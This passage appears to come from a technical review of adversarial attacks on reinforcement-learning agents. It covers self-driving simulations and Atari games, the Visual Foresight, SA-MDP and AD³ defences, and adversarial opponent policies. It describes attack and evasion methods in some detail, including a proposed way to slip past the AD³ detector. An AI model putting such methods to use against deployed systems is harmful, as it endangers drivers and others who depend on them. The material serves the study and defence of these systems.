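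A misread sign also has to affect how the car is driven to do harm. If a car only displays the speed limit, the driver decides how to respond. A car that adjusts its speed automatically may check the sign against a map first.

### Changing the road

An attacker can also leave the car's sensors alone and change how the car moves. Xiao and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator TORCS by changing the friction of the road and the size of its bumps by up to 10 per cent. Their aim was to make the car end up in a particular bad situation, such as off the road and against an obstacle. In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for road conditions $M$ that minimise

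$$\big\lVert s^{*}-\mathbb{E}[s_t\mid M]\big\rVert_2$$

where $s^{*}$ is the target state and $s_t$ is the state that the victim reaches after $t$ steps on that road.

The experiments compared a random search, which tries different conditions at random, with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, whose reward grows as the victim gets closer to the target. Both methods were also tested on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, by changing how the robots' mass was distributed. The table shows the final distance from the target, where lower is better for the attacker.

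| Victim | Random search | Learned search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.89 | 0.0017 | 99.9% |
| HalfCheetah | 7.91 | 5.76 | 27% |
| TORCS car | 25.02 | 22.75 | 9% |

The learned search brought Hopper almost exactly to the target but barely beat random search on the car. The figures have no measure of spread, so the difference of 2.27 on TORCS could be due to chance. Xiao and colleagues also give no distance for the unaltered road, so it is impossible to tell how much either search achieved. They took the target states from runs under abnormal conditions, so the victims could evidently reach them under those conditions. If the conditions were within the 10 per cent limit, a perfect search would have brought the distance close to zero.

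Xiao and colleagues nevertheless suggest that changing the environment may be a more realistic risk than altering observations or actions, because the attacker doesn't need access to the car's software. Changing the environment is the only one of the 12 attacks in their summary that they mark as physically possible. The argument about access is reasonable, but their driving results add little support for it.

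The search also requires many trial runs with the same victim on differently altered roads, so the attacker would need a copy of the agent and an accurate simulator. The attacker would then have to give a real road the right friction and bumps. Rain can easily change a road's grip by more than 10 per cent, so a car that crashed because of such a small change would not be ready for ordinary weather.

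### Attackers with a few strikes or a plan

Two recent papers from overlapping research teams study attackers who alter the car's data while it drives. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier attacks on driving agents, including Xiao and colleagues' attack on road conditions, are often impractical because they rely on continuous interference. That objection is fair for an attacker who has to alter every image, but less convincing for a slippery road or a printed patch, because these keep working without further effort.

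Their own attacker can strike at most five times in an episode of up to 30 steps. The victim is a simulated car making a left turn at a junction without a traffic light to hold back oncoming cars. It controls only its acceleration. At each step, the attack has two parts:

- The attacker's network receives the traffic situation, the number of strikes left and the acceleration that the victim is about to choose. It decides whether to strike and, if so, which acceleration $u$ the victim should choose instead.
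- If it strikes, the attacker uses the victim's weights to find a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises $\lVert u-\pi(s+\delta)\rVert^2$, where $\pi(s+\delta)$ is the victim's acceleration after the change. This takes 50 gradient steps, and no input may change by more than ε.

The attacker's network is trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for causing a serious failure, such as a collision. It learns from experience when striking leads to a crash, whereas Lin and colleagues' strategically-timed attack strikes when the victim strongly prefers some actions to others. During training, the part of the network that chooses $u$ learns only from the steps on which the attacker strikes, because its choice has no effect on the other steps.

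Fan and colleagues put no limit on the number of strikes. Their attacker also chooses a target acceleration and finds a perturbation in 50 gradient steps, but it does this at every time step and learns to plan a sequence of changes. (Their formula for the perturbation has a plus sign where it needs a minus sign, so as printed it would push the victim away from the target acceleration.) In one test drive they show in detail, the undefended agents and several defended ones crashed around time steps 15 to 20, after several steps of small changes. Fan and colleagues conclude that errors too small to matter individually can add up to a collision.

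Both papers also train a defended agent against their own attacker. The table compares how often the defended agents and an ordinary PPO agent crashed. None of them crashed without an attack.

| ε | Five strikes, PPO | Five strikes, defended | Every step, PPO | Every step, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | not tested | not tested | 58.7% | 4.0% |
| 0.03 | 82.2% | 3.7% | 96.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 4.4% | 99.0% | 12.8% |
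| 0.07 | 90.0% | 38.7% | not tested | not tested |

Five well-timed strikes cause almost as many crashes as an attack at every step, although these results come from two papers whose PPO agents may differ. Wei and colleagues describe an earlier attack by some of the same researchers that also did about as much damage with a few strikes as continuous attacks did. An attacker who worries about detection can therefore leave most of the data untouched.

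The exact figures may be unreliable. Wei and colleagues say they trained each agent five times and tested it on 500 episodes per run. Every average should then be a multiple of 0.04 per cent, but the collision rate for PPO at ε = 0.03 is 82.17 per cent, which is not. They also report a spread of only 0.29 percentage points between runs, when chance would normally produce about 1.7. These problems make small differences between methods unreliable, but the rise from no collisions to more than 80 per cent is far too large for them to explain.

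In Fan and colleagues' results, the defended agent crashed less often at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03, although an attacker allowed to make larger changes can always choose smaller ones. Either the attacker had not learned to use the larger changes well, or the agent's training differed between the two settings. In the first case, a better attacker would have caused more crashes at 0.05.

An attack can stop a car from finishing a turn without making it crash. At ε = 0.03, an agent trained with another algorithm, TD3, completed only 3.4 per cent of its turns under attack but collided in just 45 per cent of episodes. In about half, it neither crashed nor finished the turn, and its average speed fell from 13 to 8.2 metres per second. The TD3 agent had seemed one of the most stable when Fan and colleagues tested how much a small change to a single observation altered its acceleration. Testing one step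 at a time can therefore miss a weakness that an attacker who plans ahead can exploit.

Computation time is unlikely to prevent either attack. The victim's input is only 26 numbers, so its network can be small. Tekgul and Marchal needed about a third of a millisecond for one gradient step on a simulated walking robot, so 50 steps on a network of similar size would take about 17 milliseconds.

Access to the data is a much bigger obstacle. The 26 numbers are the car's own speed and heading, plus the distance, direction, speed and direction of travel of six surrounding vehicles. In a real car, the perception software would work these out from cameras, lidar or radar. To change them directly, an attacker therefore needs malicious code between the perception software and the policy.

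An attacker outside the car would have to make the car's sensors misjudge several vehicles at once, each by a particular amount and at the right moment. Even a small ε could mean a large error on the road. If the policy considers vehicles within 200 metres and receives their distances on a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.03 lets the attacker make an oncoming car appear 6 metres closer or farther away than it is. Neither paper tests whether anyone could produce such errors from outside the car, or whether an emergency brake with its own sensor would prevent the crash.

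## What the limits mean for defence and testing

Some researchers count an attacker's practical limits as part of a defence. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) noted that an attacker cannot change the frames an agent has already stored, and that iterative attacks may be too slow to use on a robot. They thought that making perturbations even slower to compute was a promising approach. But an attacker who prepares a mask in advance does not need to change stored frames or spend time computing during the attack. In Tekgul and Marchal's tests, one such mask completely defeated the detector that Lin, Liu and colleagues had proposed.

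### Predicting the next frame

The detector, Visual Foresight, compares each new frame with a prediction. A separate network takes the last few frames and actions and predicts the next frame. The agent's policy then processes both the predicted frame $\hat x_t$ and the real one $x_t$, and the detector adds up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities:

$$D=\sum_a \big|\pi(a\mid \hat x_t)-\pi(a\mid x_t)\big|$$

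If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the agent takes the action it would have chosen for the predicted frame, so it can keep playing during an attack.

Lin and colleagues trained the prediction network on a million frames from each of five Atari games. They tested the detector against FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM and a Carlini-Wagner attack, all with ε = 0.003. The agents kept much of their score even when most steps were under attack. But all three attacks fit a new perturbation to each frame, and the attacker did not know about the detector.

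The frames used for the prediction may also be perturbed. Lin and colleagues expected this to matter little, because the attacker designs the perturbations to fool the policy, not the prediction network. That is plausible for FGSM, whose perturbation changes from frame to frame. But a fixed mask appears in the same place in every frame, like part of the background, so the prediction network may well copy it into the predicted frame. The policy would then make the same mistake on the predicted and observed frames, and $D$ would stay small. Even if the detector raised an alarm, the replacement action would be based on a masked frame.

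### Training for the worst perturbation

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) changed how the agent learns instead of adding a detector. Their method is known as SA-MDP, after its mathematical model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In this model, an attacker can replace the state $s$ that the agent sees with any state in a set $B(s)$, which here contains every image within ε of the real one. The game continues from the real state $s$.

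They prove that an attack can cost the agent at most $\alpha$ times the largest change it causes in the agent's action probabilities, where

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|r|$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, but the agent's expected return can never exceed 100. The theorem therefore guarantees something only when the probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point. It is mainly useful as a reason to train agents whose choices barely change when the input does.

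For a DQN, the training adds a penalty for each state:

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the network prefers on the clean state, and $c$ is a small positive constant. The penalty is positive if some allowed perturbation makes the network prefer another action. It stops falling once $a^*$ leads every other action by at least $c$ under every allowed perturbation.

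No computer can try every image in $B(s)$. PGD can search for the worst one, but may miss it. Convex relaxation instead calculates bounds on how far the Q-values can move. These bounds may be wider than necessary, but the Q-values never move beyond them, so the bounds can also prove that no perturbation within ε would change a given action.

Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari agents this way for ε = 1/255, or one brightness level. On Pong and Freeway, they proved that no perturbation of that size would change any action in the 50 test games. The proof covers every attack within the bound, including universal masks and attacks that use write access to memory. On RoadRunner, they could prove this for only 47.5 per cent of actions, though a 50-step PGD attack did not lower the score. Either the remaining actions were mostly safe as well, or PGD failed to find the perturbations that would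 have changed them.

### Testing both defences on Pong

Tekgul and Marchal tested both defences against their own attacks and two older ones. The table shows the average score over ten games of Pong.

| Attack | No defence, ε = 0.01 | Visual Foresight, 0.01 | Visual Foresight, 0.02 | SA-MDP, 0.01 | SA-MDP, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | −14.6 |
| OSFW | −20 | −19.7 | −19.7 | 21 | −20.5 |
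| UAP-S | −21 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 21 | −20.6 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 21 | −20.6 |
| OSFW(U) | −21 | −21 | −20.5 | 21 | −21 |

Visual Foresight would have had a perfect result if it had been tested only against FGSM. But it gave no protection at ε = 0.01 against OSFW(U), which takes about five seconds to prepare and almost no time to apply. Tekgul and Marchal built their own version of Visual Foresight, and its performance depends on how well it predicts frames. A better prediction network might not help, though, if it also copied the attack's mask more accurately.

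They describe Visual Foresight as effective against UAP-S, which somewhat overstates an average score of 0.7. They also report that the agent lost no games in that test. Pong has no draws, so if every game had finished, the agent would have won them all and averaged at least 1. Either some games did not finish or the two figures come from different runs.

On Pong, SA-MDP protected the agent fully against all five attacks at ε = 0.01 and failed against all five at 0.02. The larger value is about five times the size that the agent had trained for, so the failure doesn't contradict the proof. But a change of five brightness levels is still faint, and an attacker has no reason to stay within the defender's chosen bound. The collapse was specific to Pong. On Freeway, the SA-MDP agent still scored at least 29 at ε = 0.02 and about 21 at 0.05. The protection also lowered the Freeway score when there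 was no attack, to 30 from the ordinary agent's 34.

### Detecting an attack from the agent's moves

Tekgul and Marchal also proposed a detector of their own, the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³), which uses only the agent's actions and never examines the images. An agent's moves follow a pattern. In Pong, for example, an agent that has just moved up may be likely to move up again, and an attack disrupts such habits. With the settings for Pong, the detector works as follows:

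- The agent plays 12 games in a safe setting, and the detector records how often each action follows each other action.
- The agent plays 24 more safe games. The detector measures how far each one departs from the recorded pattern, and the largest departure becomes the threshold.
- In use, the detector updates the pattern of the current game at every step. It ignores the first 400 steps, then raises an alarm if the departure stays above the threshold for 90 per cent of a 200-step window. (The description of the 90 per cent rule is ambiguous, but this is the most sensible reading.)

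The measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

where $P$ is the pattern in the current game and $Q$ is the one from safe play. Suppose the agent normally repeats "up" 90 per cent of the time and does something else 10 per cent of the time. If an attack makes it 50–50, the divergence is 0.51. But if the detector has seen only one such choice so far, and it happened to be the rare one, the divergence is 2.3 without any attack. This is why AD³ has to ignore the start of each game.

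On Pong, AD³ detected all five attacks on all three types of agent without a false alarm. But the evaluation used only ten games per setting, which is too few to rule out frequent false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of normal games would still have about a 6 per cent chance of flagging none of the ten. Tekgul and Marchal also chose the detector settings that gave the best detection scores, so results on unfamiliar attacks might be worse.

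On Freeway, AD³ was perfect in 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack. It missed about half of the OSFW and OSFW(U) attacks on the PPO agent. These misses did little harm because, as Tekgul and Marchal explain, the attacks changed few of the agent's actions, as few as 20 to 30 per cent in some games, and left its score high.

Breakout was harder because an attacked game can end after 112 steps, before the pattern of moves has settled. AD³ has to start checking after 60 steps, so normal games still look unusual too. Against most attacks on the DQN, three in ten alarms were false. Against OSFW(U), AD³ caught only one attack in five, and one in five of its alarms was correct. In their conference slides, the researchers call the detector ineffective on Breakout.

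### How late the alarm comes

AD³ also needs time to detect an attack. At 15 decisions per second, 400 steps take about 27 seconds, and the alarm comes about 40 seconds into the game at the earliest. These timings assume that a step is one decision. If it were one frame, 400 steps would take under 7 seconds, but that would mean a Breakout player lost all five lives in less than 2 seconds. A car moving at 13 metres per second covers about 350 metres in 27 seconds. In the simulated left turns that Fan and colleagues studied, attacked cars crashed after 15 to 20 time steps, long before AD³ would have begun checking.

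Even a timely alarm helps only if the agent can stop safely. Tekgul and Marchal suggest that an agent suspend the game when AD³ detects an attack. Their agent lost no games of Pong this way, but they count a suspended game as not lost, however many points the agent was behind. If a car braked at every alarm, an attacker could stop it at will by triggering the alarm.

Tekgul and Marchal concede that an attacker who knows about AD³ could strike less often, but say this would make the attack less effective. The loss may be small, because the strategically-timed attack did as much damage as an attack on every frame while striking about a quarter as often. If each strike changes one action, about a quarter of actions would change, which is within the 20 to 30 per cent range that AD³ missed on Freeway. Those Freeway attacks did little damage, but well-timed ones might do much more.

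An attacker with CopyCAT's masks might be able to evade AD³ without attacking less often. They could record the agent's moves in one normal game and then force it to repeat them in the same order. The sequence would look normal to AD³, but the agent would miss the ball because the moves came at the wrong times. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### The cost of running a defence

A defence has to finish within the same interval as the agent. SA-MDP changes only the training, so it adds no time to each decision, and AD³ needs little computation beyond counting. Visual Foresight needs a second pass through the policy and one through the prediction network. Both passes use only earlier frames and actions, so the agent can run them before the next frame arrives.

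Other detectors take longer. One that Lin and colleagues used for comparison runs each frame through the policy 30 times with parts of the network randomly switched off, and treats large differences between the results as a sign of an attack. At 0.37 milliseconds per pass, this would take about 11 milliseconds on Pong, which fits between two frames. On the robot policy π0.5, 30 passes one after another would take 4.5 seconds, but the robot needs a new plan every 0.4 seconds. Running the passes in parallel would help if the robot's processor had enough spare capacity.

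A slow detector also leaves an attacker less time. If the detector took 11 milliseconds to check each frame, the attacker on Pong would have about 5 milliseconds left. That is enough for three or four gradient steps and far more than it takes to apply a prepared mask. Slowing the agent to hinder the attacker would therefore not be worthwhile.

### An attacker who only moves

The attacks described so far all require altering what the victim sees, either in the data or with a physical object such as a printed patch. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who is just another player in the same environment. They point out that a pedestrian can change what a car's camera sees by moving, but cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear.

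They tested this on two-player games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a new blocker against a fixed runner, rewarding it for winning. The blocker learned to fall to the ground in a contorted position rather than block, and the runner lost 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent against a normal blocker.

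To find out why, the researchers held the runner's information about its opponent's position constant. This runner did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78 per cent of games, but the fallen blocker's strategy no longer worked. The fallen blocker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1 per cent of games.

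The attack worked less well when the attacker had less freedom. In a sumo game, a player who falls over loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two victims, less often than normal opponents did.

This attack stays within most of the practical limits. The attacker needs one pass through its own policy per decision and no access to the victim's weights, memory or sensors. Preparation is more demanding. The attacker trained against the victim for 20 million steps, which is less than 3 per cent of the victim's own training but would take 15 days at 15 decisions per second. In practice, this training requires a simulator and a private copy of the victim that the attacker can query freely.

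None of the three defences above clearly applies. An opponent's posture can change the victim's input by far more than any small ε, so SA-MDP's proofs do not cover it. Visual Foresight would have to predict what the opponent does, and an accurate prediction would include the harmful posture. AD³ might detect the victim's odd behaviour, but probably too late in a short game. Gleave and colleagues trained the victim further against its attacker, which protected it from that attacker, but repeating the attack produced a new attacker that won by physically getting in the way. They suggest that several rounds of such training might protect against a wider range of attackers.

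Tekgul and Marchal mention this attack and a similar one that Wu, Guo and others published in 2021, but limit their study to single-player games. Gleave and colleagues chose games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because even the best possible policy can be exploitable in cooperative settings such as driving. For example, other drivers can easily hold up a car that always gives way, but it would be dangerous for the car not to do so.

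### Which attacks a test should include

Gleave and colleagues share a wider complaint that researchers test against the wrong attackers. They cite Gilmer and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that attackers do not have to keep their changes small, because they can build new images or look for ordinary ones that the network gets wrong. A test that limits the size of the change (ε) therefore leaves out much of what a real attacker could do, and it allows access to pixels that few attackers would have.

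Evidence from computer security supports the complaint. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues brought together researchers from industry and universities and could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders normally cannot access an intrusion detector's weights or query it. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks in that field require a lot of resources and achieve little.

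*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had described as real-world attacks, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. Some would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. Others were the work of academics, and it was unclear who else would have a reason to attempt them. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

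Attackers without access to gradients may still find the weaknesses that gradient attacks exploit. Qu and colleagues' single-pixel attacks on Atari agents needed no gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes to a file, test them and keep the best. The paper's own attack differs mainly in using gradients to choose the changes. Random search needs more attempts, but a gradient attack can still show testers whether such weaknesses exist.

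Limits on attackers also may not last. In 2017, Lin and colleagues could reasonably treat slow computation and stored frames as obstacles, but within four years Tekgul and Marchal had masks that avoided both. Keeping an agent's weights secret is also unreliable protection. Tekgul and Marchal downloaded the SA-MDP agents they attacked, and Gleave and colleagues used victims whose weights were public. Many robot policies also have public weights, so anyone who deploys one unchanged should assume that an attacker has them.

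The best reason to test with the strongest available attack is that weaker ones can be badly misleading. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary PPO agent controlling the simulated robot Walker2d in several ways, all with ε = 0.05.

| Perturbation | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 4,620 |
| Random noise | 4,480 |
| Attack on the agent's critic | 4,589 |
| Robust Sarsa attack | 914 |

Tests using only noise and the critic attack would have made this agent look robust. The critic attack was probably weak because lowering the critic's rating need not change what the robot does, which is also why Tekgul and Marchal's masks needed a large ε on this robot. The Robust Sarsa attack uses a new network, trained on recordings of the victim's play, to estimate how good each action is in the robot's real situation. It then searches for perturbations that lead the robot to choose a bad action.

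Sun and colleagues designed PA-AD to take this approach further by looking for the most damaging attack within a given ε. They prove that their formulation includes such an attack among its solutions, and that this is not true of common methods that treat each step separately. But a training run may fail to find it. SA-RL, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced, has the same theoretical property, yet it barely affected the DQN on Pong. An agent that scores poorly under attack is vulnerable, but it may score well only because the attack was poor. Only a proof such as Zhang and colleagues' can show that no attack within the bound would work.

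### How likely and how bad

Much of this dispute comes from confusing how likely an attack is with how much harm the worst input could do. The likelihood depends on who would want to attack the agent, what access they would have and how much time they would need. The Robust Sarsa result provides some evidence about the worst-case harm but almost none about the likelihood of an attack.

Zhang and colleagues present their work partly as protection against ordinary sensor errors, but in the same table, random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations reduced the Walker2d agent's reward by only 3 per cent. Accidental errors are very unlikely to produce the worst perturbation, so worst-case results matter most when someone might be searching for it. The noise result is not completely reassuring, because some real errors, such as those from a badly calibrated sensor, are more systematic than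 noise.

Preparing for the worst can also make an agent less useful. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which the attacker can make any state look like any other. The best ordinary policy earns a reward of 100 without an attack and nothing with one. A policy that picks its actions at random earns 50 either way, because its actions don't depend on its observations and so the attacker can't mislead it. If $q$ is the probability of an attack, the ordinary policy earns $100(1-q)$ on average, so it is better whenever $q$ is below one half.

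The trade-off is easier to judge when the defence lowers the agent's normal score less. On Pong, SA-MDP training did not lower it, so even a small chance of an attack would justify the training. On Freeway, the training lowered the normal score by 4 points out of 34, but preserved about 30 points that the agent could otherwise have lost under attack. By the same calculation, the training is worthwhile if the chance of an attack at ε = 0.01 is more than about 12 per cent. Developers of a self-driving car could not use an average like this so easily, because one crash can outweigh many smooth journeys.

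Estimates of $q$ for robots and cars are little more than guesses. Apruzzese and colleagues studied fields such as intrusion detection, where criminals have had years of practice and strong reasons to attack. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that reinforcement learning was not yet widely used outside research, so a lack of recorded attacks on such agents would not have shown that they were hard to attack.
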